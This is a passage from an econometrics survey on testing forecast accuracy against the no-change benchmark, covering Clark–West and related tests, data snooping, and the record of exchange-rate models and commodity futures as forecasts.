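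Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, extended the method to other benchmarks, including a random walk with drift. Across 48 sets of simulations at the 10 percent level, the median false rejection rate was 8 percent for their test and 0.8 percent for the unadjusted one. In simulations imitating monthly American share returns, with 120 months of data per forecast and 360 forecasts, their test detected the true model only 19 percent of the time, and the unadjusted test 3 percent. The paper reports an R² of about 5 percent for that model, but the parameters it lists imply about 0.2 percent. With an R² that low, the estimation-error condition requires nearly 600 months of data for one extra coefficient, so with 120 months the true model should have forecast less accurately than the benchmark.

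Some models show no significant improvement over the benchmark even after the adjustment. Clark and West also used the ratio of dividends to prices to forecast returns on the S&P 500 from 1964 to 2004. With 120 months of data per forecast, the model's RMSE was 1.7 percent higher than that of a constant average return, and the Clark–West statistic was 0.04.

### The objection to the Clark–West test

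Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, argued that economists were misreading significant Clark–West results as proof of better forecasts. They re-examined models based on Taylor rules, which link a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. The Clark–West test rejected the random walk for as many as 10 of 12 currencies, yet the models' RMSE was higher than the random walk's for 11 of the 12. In all ten rejections, the slope from regressing actual changes on forecasts was below or close to one half, as the algebra implies.

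Rogoff and Stavrakeva also found that the ordinary critical values can mislead. In another set of models, the Clark–West statistic for the Greek currency was 2.5, which would usually be significant at the 1 percent level. They checked it with a bootstrap, which generates many artificial histories that follow a random walk and repeats the test on each. About 70 percent of those histories produced a statistic at least as high. They recommend bootstrapped versions of the Diebold–Mariano statistic and the relative RMSE. They add that a significant Clark–West result can still be useful because, in theory, some weighted average of the model's forecast and the no-change forecast then has a lower mean squared error than the no-change forecast alone. However, the weights are hard to choose in advance.

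The simulated size of 0.3 percent is a serious fault in a test of whether a price follows a random walk, but not in a test of forecasting accuracy. When the random walk is true, a model with estimated coefficients forecasts worse than the random walk, so an accuracy test should almost never favor the model. The econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed an accuracy test that treats estimation error as part of the forecasting method. Kunst (2018) notes that their test remains valid for nested models.

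A researcher who only wants to know whether a variable has predictive content may not need an out-of-sample test. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015) shows that out-of-sample tests of equal accuracy are equivalent to tests of simple hypotheses about a model's coefficients, which conventional methods can test with more power. The Clark–West test is therefore most useful as a supplement to the relative RMSE, which measures how well the model forecast. When that ratio is above 1, a significant Clark–West statistic suggests that the model might have done better by forecasting smaller changes.

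### Overlapping forecasts and related contracts

The sample-size calculation assumes independent forecasts, but many studies use overlapping ones. A researcher with 20 years of monthly data can make a 12-month forecast every month, for a total of 229, but the data contain only 20 non-overlapping 12-month periods. Two forecasts made a month apart share eleven of their twelve monthly shocks, so their errors are usually similar.

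If the model's own forecasts also change slowly, the variance of the average loss differential is about 12 times what the formula for independent forecasts gives. The standard error is then too small by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and an apparent statistic of 3.5 is really about 1. Researchers usually correct for this with a standard error that includes the covariances between nearby loss differentials. In small samples they may also apply a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which the software company Aptech gives in its documentation. For P forecasts at a horizon of h periods, it multiplies the statistic by

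√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P].

With 60 forecasts at a 12-month horizon, the factor is 0.81, so a statistic of 2 falls to 1.6.

The choice of standard error can greatly affect how often a test wrongly rejects the random walk. Clark and West applied a related test to simulated random walks at the 10 percent level. The test rejected the random walk in 9 to 11 percent of cases at horizons from 6 to 36 months when it used a standard error designed for overlapping forecasts. With a common general-purpose standard error, the rejection rate rose from 12 percent at 6 months to 18 percent at 12 months and 31 percent at 36 months. A researcher could easily mistake this pattern for predictability that increases with the horizon.

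A similar problem arises if a model beats the no-change forecast for all twelve maturities of crude oil futures. The twelve prices respond to much the same news, so these are not twelve independent successes. If each pair of loss differentials has a correlation of 0.9, averaging across the twelve maturities gives about as much information as 1.1 independent contracts would. One remedy is to average the loss differentials across maturities on each date and test the single series. Another is a bootstrap that resamples whole dates, which keeps each date's twelve results together.

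The exchange rates in a study may not be independent of one another. Rogoff and Stavrakeva re-examined a study of 18 exchange rates against the dollar up to 2005. Nine of the currencies belonged to countries that adopted the euro, so after 1999 the study was in effect forecasting the same exchange rate for all nine.

### Searching over many models

If a researcher tests 20 useless, independent models at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64 percent. With 100 such models, it is over 99 percent. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions. White considers the problem almost unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study.

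White's reality check tests all the models together, under the null hypothesis that none is more accurate than the benchmark (Corradi and Swanson, 2011). The researcher calculates each model's average loss differential and keeps the largest. A bootstrap then resamples the dates in blocks, using the same dates for every model, and shifts each model's results so that its expected advantage is zero. The p-value is the share of resampled histories in which the largest average is at least as high as the largest in the original data.

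For the best of 100 independent models, the correction raises the critical value at the 5 percent level from 1.645 to about 3.3. If that model has an R² of 1 percent, its expected statistic reaches 3.3 only after about 4,300 forecasts, or 17 years of daily data. The correction is smaller when models make similar forecasts, and the bootstrap accounts for this because it keeps the models' results for each date together.

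White's reality check treats every model as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding many poor models to the set makes it harder for a good one to pass. Peter Reinhard Hansen addressed this weakness in 2005 with a test of superior predictive ability. His test first divides each model's average advantage over the benchmark by its standard error, so that an erratic model does not dominate. It then prevents models that did much worse than the benchmark from raising the threshold.

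Neither test can correct for models that a researcher tried but did not report, or for earlier studies of the same prices. Researchers can limit the problem by publishing their models and tests before they see the results, as a 2026 study of machine-learning forecasts did.

A researcher can also try several dates for ending the estimation period and starting the test period, because the data don't determine where the split should fall. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) shows that choosing the date after trying several can make false rejections far more common than the stated significance level implies. The risk is greatest when the test period is short.

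### Better, worse, equivalent or undecided

Two forecasts may differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference. With 20 years of monthly forecasts from a model whose true R² is 1 percent, a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5 percent level would miss the model's advantage over the random walk about four times in five, even without estimation error.

To show equivalence, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter. The researcher should set this margin before seeing the results, based on how the forecast will be used. Suppose the margin is 1 percent of the RMSE in either direction. If the 90 percent confidence interval for the relative RMSE lies entirely between 0.99 and 1.01, the researcher can reject both a gain and a loss of more than 1 percent, each at the 5 percent level. The table applies this margin to invented results.

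| Relative RMSE | 90 percent interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.962 to 0.988 | Better, by more than the margin |
| 0.996 | 0.993 to 0.999 | Better, but equivalent within the margin |
| 1.001 | 0.995 to 1.007 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.985 | 0.960 to 1.010 | Undecided |
| 1.022 | 1.012 to 1.032 | Worse, by more than the margin |

The model with the inconclusive result has a larger estimated gain than the one at 0.996, but the data are compatible with anything from a 4 percent improvement to a 1 percent loss.

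Establishing equivalence also takes a lot of data. Suppose the standard deviation of a model's forecast changes is one tenth that of the actual changes. With 240 independent forecasts, the 90 percent interval extends about 0.011 on either side of the estimate, so even a relative RMSE of exactly 1 would be inconclusive. With 1,250 forecasts, about five years of daily data, the interval extends about 0.005 on either side, and any estimate between 0.995 and 1.005 would establish equivalence. The interval is narrower for a model that rarely forecasts much change, because its errors are almost the same as the benchmark's. Such a model can therefore be found equivalent even if its forecasts contain no useful information.

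A forecaster must still choose a model when a test does not show which one is more accurate. Many researchers keep the simpler model unless the more complex one is significantly better. Kunst questions whether this habit improves accuracy in samples of practical size, because adding a Diebold–Mariano test to a forecasting contest tends to favor the simpler model.

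## Exchange rates: economic models against the no-change forecast

The no-change forecast became the standard benchmark for exchange rates after Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared it with the leading economic models in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*. The major currencies had floated for less than a decade, and the models seemed to explain their movements well in the data used to estimate them. Out of sample, none of the models forecast better than a driftless random walk at horizons of one to twelve months. Economists have tried to beat the random walk ever since, with some success at horizons of several years and much less at shorter ones.

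### The 1983 test

Meese and Rogoff tested three structural models, meaning models whose variables come from economic theory. All three start from the supply of money and the demand for it. If the supply of dollars grows faster than the supply of marks, for example, the dollar should fall against the mark. Each model is a version of the equation

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅B + a₆B\* + u.

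Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, m the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of real income, r the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, B the cumulative trade balance, and u an error term. Asterisks mark the foreign country's variables.

- The flexible-price model of Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson assumes purchasing power parity, meaning that exchange rates move to offset differences in inflation. It omits the inflation and trade terms.
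- The sticky-price model of Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel lets prices adjust slowly, and adds expected inflation.
- The model of Peter Hooper and John Morton also includes the trade balances, which may change a currency's long-run value.

Meese and Rogoff also tried the forward rate, a random walk with drift, and six techniques for forecasting an exchange rate from its own past. They also tried a vector autoregression, which regresses each variable on past values of all the variables and leaves out most of the economic theory.

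The monthly data ran from March 1973 to June 1981 and covered the dollar against the mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They repeated this for each later month in the sample.

A structural model needs next year's money supply, income and interest rates to forecast next year's exchange rate. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual figures, so a model couldn't fail merely because these variables were hard to predict. This tested the structural models' fit, or how well they accounted for exchange rates once the other variables were known, rather than their ability to forecast using only information available on the day of the forecast.

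Even with this help, no structural model in the main comparison had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The vector autoregression and the main univariate model did not beat it either, and the forward rate beat it only for the mark at twelve months. Because the demand for money had been unstable in the 1970s, Meese and Rogoff also estimated versions of the structural models with price levels in place of money supplies. The table gives the RMSEs for these versions as approximate percentages of the exchange rate.

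| Exchange rate | Horizon | No-change forecast | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 month | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| | 12 months | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 month | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| | 12 months | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 month | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| | 12 months | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
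| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 month | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| | 12 months | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

At twelve months, the models' errors were 9 to 48 percent larger than those of the no-change forecast, which was also inaccurate. Its RMSE for the yen was 18.3 percent at twelve months, well above the 12.8 percent that the square-root rule predicts from its one-month RMSE of 3.70 percent. The yen had moved in long swings, which no structural model in the table captured.

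### Small wins and a short sample

Some of the many model variants beat the no-change forecast. With past inflation as a proxy for expected inflation, the sticky-price and Hooper–Morton models had lower RMSEs for the mark at one month, by what Meese and Rogoff call 0.02 and 0.05 percent. They appear to mean percentage points of RMSE, since elsewhere they describe 16.0 against 19.4 as "3.4 percent better". The relative RMSEs would then be about 0.99 and 0.98. Even for the larger gain, an expected Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.96 would require about 480 independent monthly forecasts, or 40 years of data, and the test period had about 55 forecasts. Both models did worse than the benchmark at longer horizons.

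Other gains over the no-change forecast were much larger. For the yen against the mark at twelve months, the sticky-price model had an RMSE of 16.0, compared with 19.4 for the no-change forecast, a ratio of 0.82. But the test period contains only four non-overlapping twelve-month periods. If two forecasts are equally good, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of them will be more accurate in all four periods, and Meese and Rogoff tried many combinations of model, currency and horizon. Averaging forecasts did not reliably help either. Some pairs beat the benchmark at one month, but none did so for more than one exchange rate.

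The short sample also limits what can be concluded from the no-change forecast's better performance. Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the models were not significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast, not that it was significantly more accurate than the models. Their claim was clear without a formal test because the models' RMSEs were almost always higher.

The models might have failed because eight years of data were too little to estimate them. Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested this in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* by taking most coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. They tried a wide range of values, but the models never beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months. Estimation error was therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

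The same paper suggested that economic variables matter more over longer periods. In a vector autoregression for the United States and Germany, surprises in the exchange rate itself accounted for 79 to 94 percent of the variance of one-month forecast errors, depending on the order of the variables. At 36 months, the share was 48 to 60 percent.

### More data and newer models

*Was It Real?* (Meese and Rogoff, 1985) added three more years of data and a significance test that remains valid when forecasts overlap. Its forecasts covered November 1980 to June 1984, and the models were again given the actual future values of their explanatory variables. The sticky-price model now had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast for the dollar/yen and mark/pound rates. The Hooper–Morton model did better than the no-change forecast for the dollar/pound and mark/pound rates at every horizon. None of these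 gains was statistically significant, although the sticky-price model's gain for the dollar/yen rate came close. Meese and Rogoff acknowledged that a model could clearly beat the no-change forecast for a particular currency over some shorter periods, but they did not think such relations would last.

By the 1990s, economists had newer models that used productivity, government debt and foreign assets. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005), in *Empirical exchange rate models of the nineties*, tested two of these alongside purchasing power parity, interest rate parity and the sticky-price model. They forecast five dollar exchange rates 1, 4 and 20 quarters ahead, in test periods that began in 1983 and 1987 and ended in 2000. Of 216 Diebold–Mariano tests at the 10 percent level, 151 found no significant difference in accuracy. The no-change forecast was significantly more accurate in 63 tests,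 and a model was in 2. If the models and the benchmark had been equally accurate, chance would have produced about 11 significant results in each direction.

Both wins came from one model of the dollar/mark rate, which combined price levels, real interest rates, government debt, foreign assets and other variables. Its relative RMSE at one quarter was 0.74 in the shorter test period and 0.83 in the longer one, but it used the actual future values of those variables. At 20 quarters, the same specification had relative RMSEs of 1.59 and 1.99.

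The models were better at predicting whether a currency would rise or fall. They were right significantly more than half the time in 50 of the 216 cases, and significantly less than half the time in 23. Purchasing power parity correctly predicted the direction of the Canadian dollar in 94 percent of the 20-quarter forecasts in the shorter test period. Its relative RMSE was still 1.25, because it often got the size of the movement wrong. The economists Imad Moosa and Kelly Burns have objected to RMSE partly because it does not measure directional accuracy. However, the test period contained only two complete, non-overlapping five-year periods, so the 94 percent may reflect little more than one long movement.

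Later reviews remained cautious. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Forecasting with Long Maturity Forward Rates* (Darvas and Schepp, 2024) quotes Barbara Rossi's 2013 survey, which called the driftless random walk "the toughest benchmark". It also cites a 2019 update by Yin-Wong Cheung and co-authors, which tested eight models. The most promising forecasts came from the real exchange rate, which is the exchange rate adjusted for the two countries' price levels.

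### Long horizons and many currencies

If an exchange rate slowly returns to a level set by prices or money supplies, little of the movement will happen in one quarter, but much of it may happen over four years. Engel and colleagues looked for such movements in 18 dollar exchange rates from 1983 to 2005. They measured the gap between each exchange rate and its value according to a model, and used the gap to forecast the change over the next quarter and the next 16 quarters. Unlike the 1983 test, this one did not give the models future values of their explanatory variables.

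One set of forecasts used a separate equation for each currency. The other used panel estimation, which estimates a common response to the gap from data on all 18 currencies and so reduces estimation error. The table gives the average ratio of the model's RMSE to that of the driftless random walk, followed in parentheses by the number of currencies for which the model was more accurate.

| Basis of the forecast | Panel, 1 quarter | Panel, 16 quarters | Separate equations, 16 quarters |
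|---|---|---|---|
| Money and income | 1.013 (7) | 0.945 (11) | 1.46 (1) |
| Purchasing power parity | 1.004 (8) | 0.874 (14) | 1.33 (4) |
| Taylor rule | 1.008 (2) | 1.142 (5) | 1.12 (6) |

With panel estimation, purchasing power parity reduced the error of four-year forecasts by an average of 13 percent. The results varied among currencies, from a relative RMSE of 0.58 for the Swiss franc to 1.40 for the Spanish peseta. The 18 results are far from independent because all the exchange rates are against the dollar, half the currencies became part of the euro, and the 23 years contain only five non-overlapping four-year periods. Engel and colleagues warned that their findings "might prove fleeting".

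The 1983 result covered horizons of up to a year, so success at a four-year horizon does not contradict it. At one quarter, where the two studies overlap, all three models were slightly less accurate on average than the no-change forecast. To overturn the 1983 result, panel forecasts would have to beat the no-change forecast at horizons of up to a year too.

The models did better against a random walk with drift. At 16 quarters, the panel's average relative RMSEs were 0.77 for money and income, 0.70 for purchasing power parity and 0.92 for the Taylor rule. Engel and colleagues considered this comparison at least as fair, because a forecaster in 1983 had no theoretical reason to assume zero drift. The pound fell from $2.58 in June 1973 to $1.09 in February 1985, so a continued decline would have seemed plausible, but it rose to $1.87 by May 1988. Over the whole test, estimating the drift raised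 the random walk's four-year RMSE for the pound by about 50 percent. A model that beats the random walk with drift but not the no-change forecast may therefore do so only because it doesn't extrapolate an old trend.

Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, welcomed the work but wrote that things looked good only "if we can call the glass 10 percent full". In Rogoff's view, the models had some success in the minutes after economic news and over several years, but horizons from one month to one year remained the problem. Rogoff named one exception, the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, whose movements follow the world prices of the commodities those countries export. Forecasting with that relation still requires predicting the commodity prices.

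### Can a good model fit badly?

Rogoff also disagreed with Engel and colleagues about what the 1983 failure meant. The Engel–West theorem explains why a correct model may be unable to forecast an exchange rate. Rogoff replied that it does not explain why the models fit so badly even when given the actual values of their variables. Because the interest rates in those models should already reflect traders' expectations, he thought the poor fit must come from unstable coefficients, missing variables or some other fault.

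Engel and colleagues answered that a test of this kind depends on how one writes the model. Suppose the exchange rate s equals a fundamental x plus an error u. It is then equally true that

s = ⅔s + ⅓(x + u).

If a researcher puts the actual values of s and x into the right-hand side of this equation, the remaining error is only u/3, so the RMSE falls by two thirds although the theory has not changed. Rogoff considered this an avoidable mistake, because most researchers would not use an exchange rate to explain itself. Engel and colleagues were also thinking of a less obvious case, where the forward rate appears on the right-hand side. Rogoff thought this was almost the same thing, since forward and spot rates move nearly one for one.

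The objection is a good reason to distrust a close fit if the explanatory variables contain the exchange rate in some form. It is a weaker defense of the 1983 models. Their equation did not include the current exchange rate as an explanatory variable, and they still did worse than the no-change forecast, which used no economic information.

### Forecasting with long-maturity forward rates

Darvas and Schepp make a stronger claim than Engel and colleagues because their model beats the no-change forecast at every horizon from one month to five years. Their only explanatory variable is a forward rate with a maturity of several years, which they calculate from the spot rate and the two countries' interest rates. Suppose a foreign currency costs $1.20 and ten-year interest rates are 4 percent in the United States and 2 percent abroad. The ten-year forward rate is then 1.20 × (1.04/1.02)¹⁰, or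 about $1.46.

Darvas and Schepp use the Engel–West model to argue that a long-maturity forward rate is related to the gap between a currency's current value and the value its fundamentals imply. They forecast a fall in the spot rate when the forward rate is unusually high. In monthly data on the mark and the dollar from 1979 to January 2023, a ten-year forward rate 10 percent above its average implied a fall of about 0.4 percent in the spot rate over the next month. To forecast further ahead, they estimate how quickly the forward rate returns to its average and repeat the one-month forecast.

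They estimated the model on data up to 1989 and tested it from January 1990 to January 2023, using the euro in place of the mark from 1999. The relative RMSEs below, for the mark and the dollar, are the square roots of their ratios of mean squared errors.

| Horizon | 3-year forward rate | 5-year forward rate | 10-year forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
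| 36 months | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 60 months | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

These are true forecasts, made from interest and exchange rates that were available at the time and never revised. The gain at one month is only 0.3 percent, but Darvas and Schepp find it statistically significant for the five-year forward rate, with a p-value of 0.02. When the exchange rate is unpredictable, estimation error usually makes a model less accurate than the benchmark. Their bootstrap allows for this, so even a relative RMSE just below 1 can be significant evidence that the exchange rate is somewhat predictable.

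The five-year forward rate's gain of 5 percent at twelve months, which corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of 10 percent, would matter more if it lasted. By the earlier calculation, a gain of this size would require 146 independent forecasts for the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic to reach 1.96, but the test period contains only 33 non-overlapping years.

Darvas and Schepp proposed the model in a 2007 working paper with forecasts up to 2006, so the later years are a particularly useful test. With the five-year forward rate, the relative RMSE at 36 months was 0.67 for 2000–06, 1.83 for 2007–10 and 0.74 for 2011–23. In 2007–10, the model predicted the direction correctly only 19 percent of the time. Darvas and Schepp suggest that demand for safe assets and new monetary policies after the collapse of Lehman Brothers had changed what forecasters could learn about currencies from long-term interest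 rates. That is plausible, but a forecaster in 2007 could not have known when to stop using the model or when to resume.

The choice of currencies is another weakness. Darvas and Schepp report detailed results for the three exchange rates among the dollar, the mark (later the euro) and the pound. They chose these partly because tests indicated that the long-maturity forward rates return to an average, but those tests used data up to January 2023, which a forecaster in 1990 could not have had. They say the model also forecast well for nine other currency pairs, but leave those results for later research.

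This is the most direct challenge to the 1983 conclusion among the recent results, because it covers the same horizons without using future information. To overturn that conclusion, the model would have to keep beating the no-change forecast at horizons of up to a year, in data after January 2023 and for currencies chosen beforehand.

### A better fit since 1999

Models much like those of 1983 now fit the dollar far better than they did then. Engel and Wu (2025), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, regressed monthly changes in dollar exchange rates on real interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance and the previous month's real exchange rate. They also included measures of global financial risk and of demand for safe, easily traded dollar assets. For seven currencies, the R² from January 1999 to August 2023 ranged from 0.24 for the pound to 0.38 for the Australian dollar.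 From 1973 to 1998, a similar equation without the measure of demand for dollar assets had an R² of only 0.05 to 0.14. The fit since 1999 is still poor for the Swiss franc and the yen, with R² values of 0.11 and 0.08.

Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to better monetary policy. If traders trust a central bank to control inflation, high inflation leads them to expect higher interest rates, which make the currency more attractive. Without that trust, the exchange rate can depend on expectations that have little to do with economic conditions. Earlier studies that Engel and colleagues reviewed support this account. In the 1990s, the dollar tended to rise within minutes of news that US inflation was higher than expected. From 1979 to 1984, when the Federal Reserve was less known for controlling inflation, the dollar's response to such news was mixed.

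Engel and Wu also repeated the 1983 test. They estimated the equation on 20 years of data at a time and predicted each following month from March 1993 to August 2023. The early results were poor for most currencies, but by the end of the period the Clark–West statistic significantly favored the model for all seven. The result held when they left out 2008 and 2009, although the statistic then did not become significant until 2015 for the New Zealand dollar and 2020 for the pound.

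As Engel and Wu emphasize, this is a test of fit, not forecasting. The model explains the exchange rate in March using interest rates, inflation and financial risk in the same month. These variables explain 27 percent of the monthly variation in the euro in the equation for 1999–2023. If a forecaster in February could predict only 5 percent of the variation in their combined effect, the forecast would explain 0.27 × 0.05, or 1.35 percent, of the variation in the euro. Its relative RMSE would be 0.993, almost no improvement on the no-change forecast, even though the model fits past data well.

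The exchange-rate data also make the benchmark easier to beat. Engel and Wu use monthly averages. Meese and Rogoff used rates from a single day for the mark, the yen and the pound, partly because averaging a random walk makes its successive changes correlated. If the daily rate follows a driftless random walk and a month has 21 trading days, the rate on the last day of a month forecasts the next month's average with an RMSE 27 percent lower than if the forecast were the current month's average. This removes 46 percent of the squared error, a larger share than the main Engel–Wu equation explains for any currency. A real forecaster would therefore have a much stronger no-change forecast to beat, though this doesn't make the economic relations false.

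Engel and Wu have nonetheless weakened the old claim that exchange rates have almost no connection with economic conditions. To overturn the 1983 result on fit, their model would also need a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast, which a significant Clark–West statistic does not guarantee. It would have to achieve this using single-day exchange rates and at horizons of up to twelve months. To be useful to a forecaster, it would have to do the same using only what was known in February about March.

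## Commodity futures as forecasts of spot prices, by contract maturity

Commodity futures prices offer an alternative to the no-change forecast. The price of a six-month oil futures contract, for example, can be used as a forecast of the spot price in six months. This requires no model or estimated coefficients, so the estimation error that makes exchange-rate models less accurate can't explain a poor result here. The European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Federal Reserve officials have used oil futures prices this way. In June 2008 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, cited the "poor recent record" of commodity futures and asked whether policymakers should continue to use them.

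A fair test matches each contract's maturity to the forecast horizon. Suppose oil costs $30 a barrel on the spot market at the end of January and $29 for delivery in three months. If the spot price at the end of April is $33, the no-change forecast was $3 too low and the futures price was $4 too low. The researcher repeats this comparison for every later month to calculate the relative RMSE of three-month futures, then does the same for the other maturities, comparing twelve-month contracts, for example, with the spot price a year later.

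### Crude oil from 1991 to 2007

*What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) makes this comparison for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American grade of crude oil, from January 1991 to February 2007. It reports ratios of mean squared errors, which the table converts to relative RMSEs and dollars a barrel.

| Maturity and horizon | No-change RMSE | Ratio of mean squared errors | Relative RMSE | Futures RMSE compared with no-change |
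|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.65 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 3 cents higher |
| 3 months | $4.42 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 7 cents lower |
| 6 months | $5.84 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 20 cents higher |
| 9 months | $6.82 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 53 cents higher |
| 12 months | $8.12 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 66 cents higher |

Futures beat the no-change forecast only at three months, by 7 cents on a typical error of $4.42, with a p-value of 0.35. Detecting a true gain of 3 percent in squared error would take about 500 independent forecasts, by the same calculation as for the Diebold–Mariano test, and the test period contains only 64 non-overlapping quarters. But by mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, futures did 2 percent, or about 6 cents, worse than the no-change forecast at three months.

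The 66-cent loss at twelve months is not statistically significant either. Alquist and Kilian tested only whether futures were more accurate than the no-change forecast, and their p-value of 0.90 implies a p-value of about 0.10 for the claim that futures were less accurate. A forecaster at the time would have done better with the no-change forecast, but sixteen years of data are not enough to establish that this would continue.

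The price of oil rose over these years, while the twelve-month futures price was on average below the spot price. A year after each forecast, the spot price was on average $2.54 above the no-change forecast and $4.01 above the futures price. Alquist and Kilian attribute the larger error of futures mainly to swings in the futures price around the spot price, and less to the average gap between the two. But in their own figures, the square of the average error accounts for about 85 percent of the difference in mean squared error at twelve months. Futures were therefore less accurate largely because they were too low during one long rise in the price of oil.

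Attempts to correct such a bias have usually made the forecasts worse. Alquist and Kilian estimated how the spot price had responded in the past to the gap between futures and spot prices, and adjusted each forecast accordingly. At six months, this raised the relative RMSE from 1.03 to 1.23. Reeve and Vigfusson tried a similar correction for risk premiums in fifteen commodities, using the latest 30 months of data each time. Because the estimated coefficients kept changing, the corrected forecasts were less accurate than the unadjusted futures price in every case except natural gas at three months from 2003 to 2010.

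### Professional forecasters and thinly traded contracts

Professional forecasters did worse than futures. Alquist and Kilian used a monthly survey by the British company Consensus Economics, which initially covered more than 100 private firms and later about 70. The average of the firms' forecasts had an RMSE of $5.54 at three months and $10.40 at twelve, or 25 and 28 percent above the no-change forecast. Unlike the gaps between futures and the no-change forecast, these are too large to attribute easily to chance. If the survey and the benchmark were equally accurate, the probability of gaps this large would be about 3 in 1,000 at three months and 2 in 100 at twelve. The firms also underestimated the rise in oil prices by an average of $4.81 a barrel over twelve months.

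Government forecasters have a similar record. In *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World*, Baumeister and Kilian describe the US Energy Information Administration's short-term forecasts as largely judgmental and "not particularly successful" against the no-change forecast. Both comparisons concern averages or official figures, so an individual forecaster may have done better.

Alquist and Kilian stopped at twelve months because few traders dealt in longer contracts, even in the mid-2000s. The New York exchange had introduced a seven-year oil contract in 1999, but trading volume fell steeply with maturity. Sources in the oil industry told them that one trader signing a couple of the longer contracts could move the price by several dollars in a day. Policymakers nevertheless relied on these prices. In 2004 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, used the six-year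 contract to judge the long-term price of supply.

### Differences among commodities

Oil was one of the less predictable fuels. In *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures*, Chinn and Coibion (2013) compared futures with the no-change forecast for 14 commodities from 1990 to 2012, starting in 1997 for base metals. They used the one-month contract price as the spot price, so their six-month contract forecasts a price five months ahead. They did this partly because much spot trading in oil is done through one-month contracts. The table gives their relative RMSEs.

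| Commodity | 3-month contract | 6-month contract | 12-month contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Heating oil | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Natural gas | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gasoline | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Corn | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Soybeans | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Wheat | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Gold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Silver | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five base metals | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.02 | 1.00–1.07 |

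Futures were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast only for natural gas at three months and gasoline at three and six months, using a 5 percent significance level. They were significantly less accurate for soybeans at six months. With 42 comparisons, one or two such results could easily be luck, but the gains for gasoline are probably too large to be luck.

Futures prices succeed with fuels partly because they reflect traders' knowledge that some fuels tend to cost more at certain times of year, which the no-change forecast leaves out. In Chinn and Coibion's data, the gap between the three-month and one-month futures prices explained 24 percent of the variation in later changes in the price of natural gas. After they removed the seasonal pattern, it explained 14 percent, still far more than the 3 percent for crude oil. For natural gas and gasoline, a forecast that used last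 year's seasonal pattern would be a harder benchmark to beat.

Metals are cheap to store, so their futures prices stay so close to spot prices that the relative RMSE can hardly differ from 1. Gold futures can still beat a random walk without predicting when the price will rise. The twelve-month gold contract had a relative RMSE of 0.81 from 2003 to 2012, compared with 0.99 for the whole period. Gold futures for later delivery almost always cost more than those for early delivery, so they almost always forecast a rise, and gold rose during those years. But a larger gap between the two prices tended to precede a smaller rise or a fall. A random walk with a fixed upward drift could have beaten one without drift in the same way.

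Chinn and Coibion also asked whether thin trading explains why some futures prices are more biased than others. Markets with more trading relative to the number of open contracts did show less bias, but this accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences. They also found that crude-oil futures prices did not reflect all available information. Adding the prices of heating-oil and natural-gas futures raised the explained share of twelve-month changes in the price of crude from 7 to 11 percent, though they did not test this relation out of sample.

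Reeve and Vigfusson obtained similar results for 1990 to 2010. Converted from mean squared errors, their relative RMSEs for roughly a year ahead were 0.96 for crude oil, 0.93 for natural gas, 0.88 for corn and 1.04 for copper. Only three of their thirty comparisons for the full period showed a significant difference. The oddest results were for live cattle, where futures were 13 percent more accurate than the no-change forecast at three months but 26 percent less accurate at eight.

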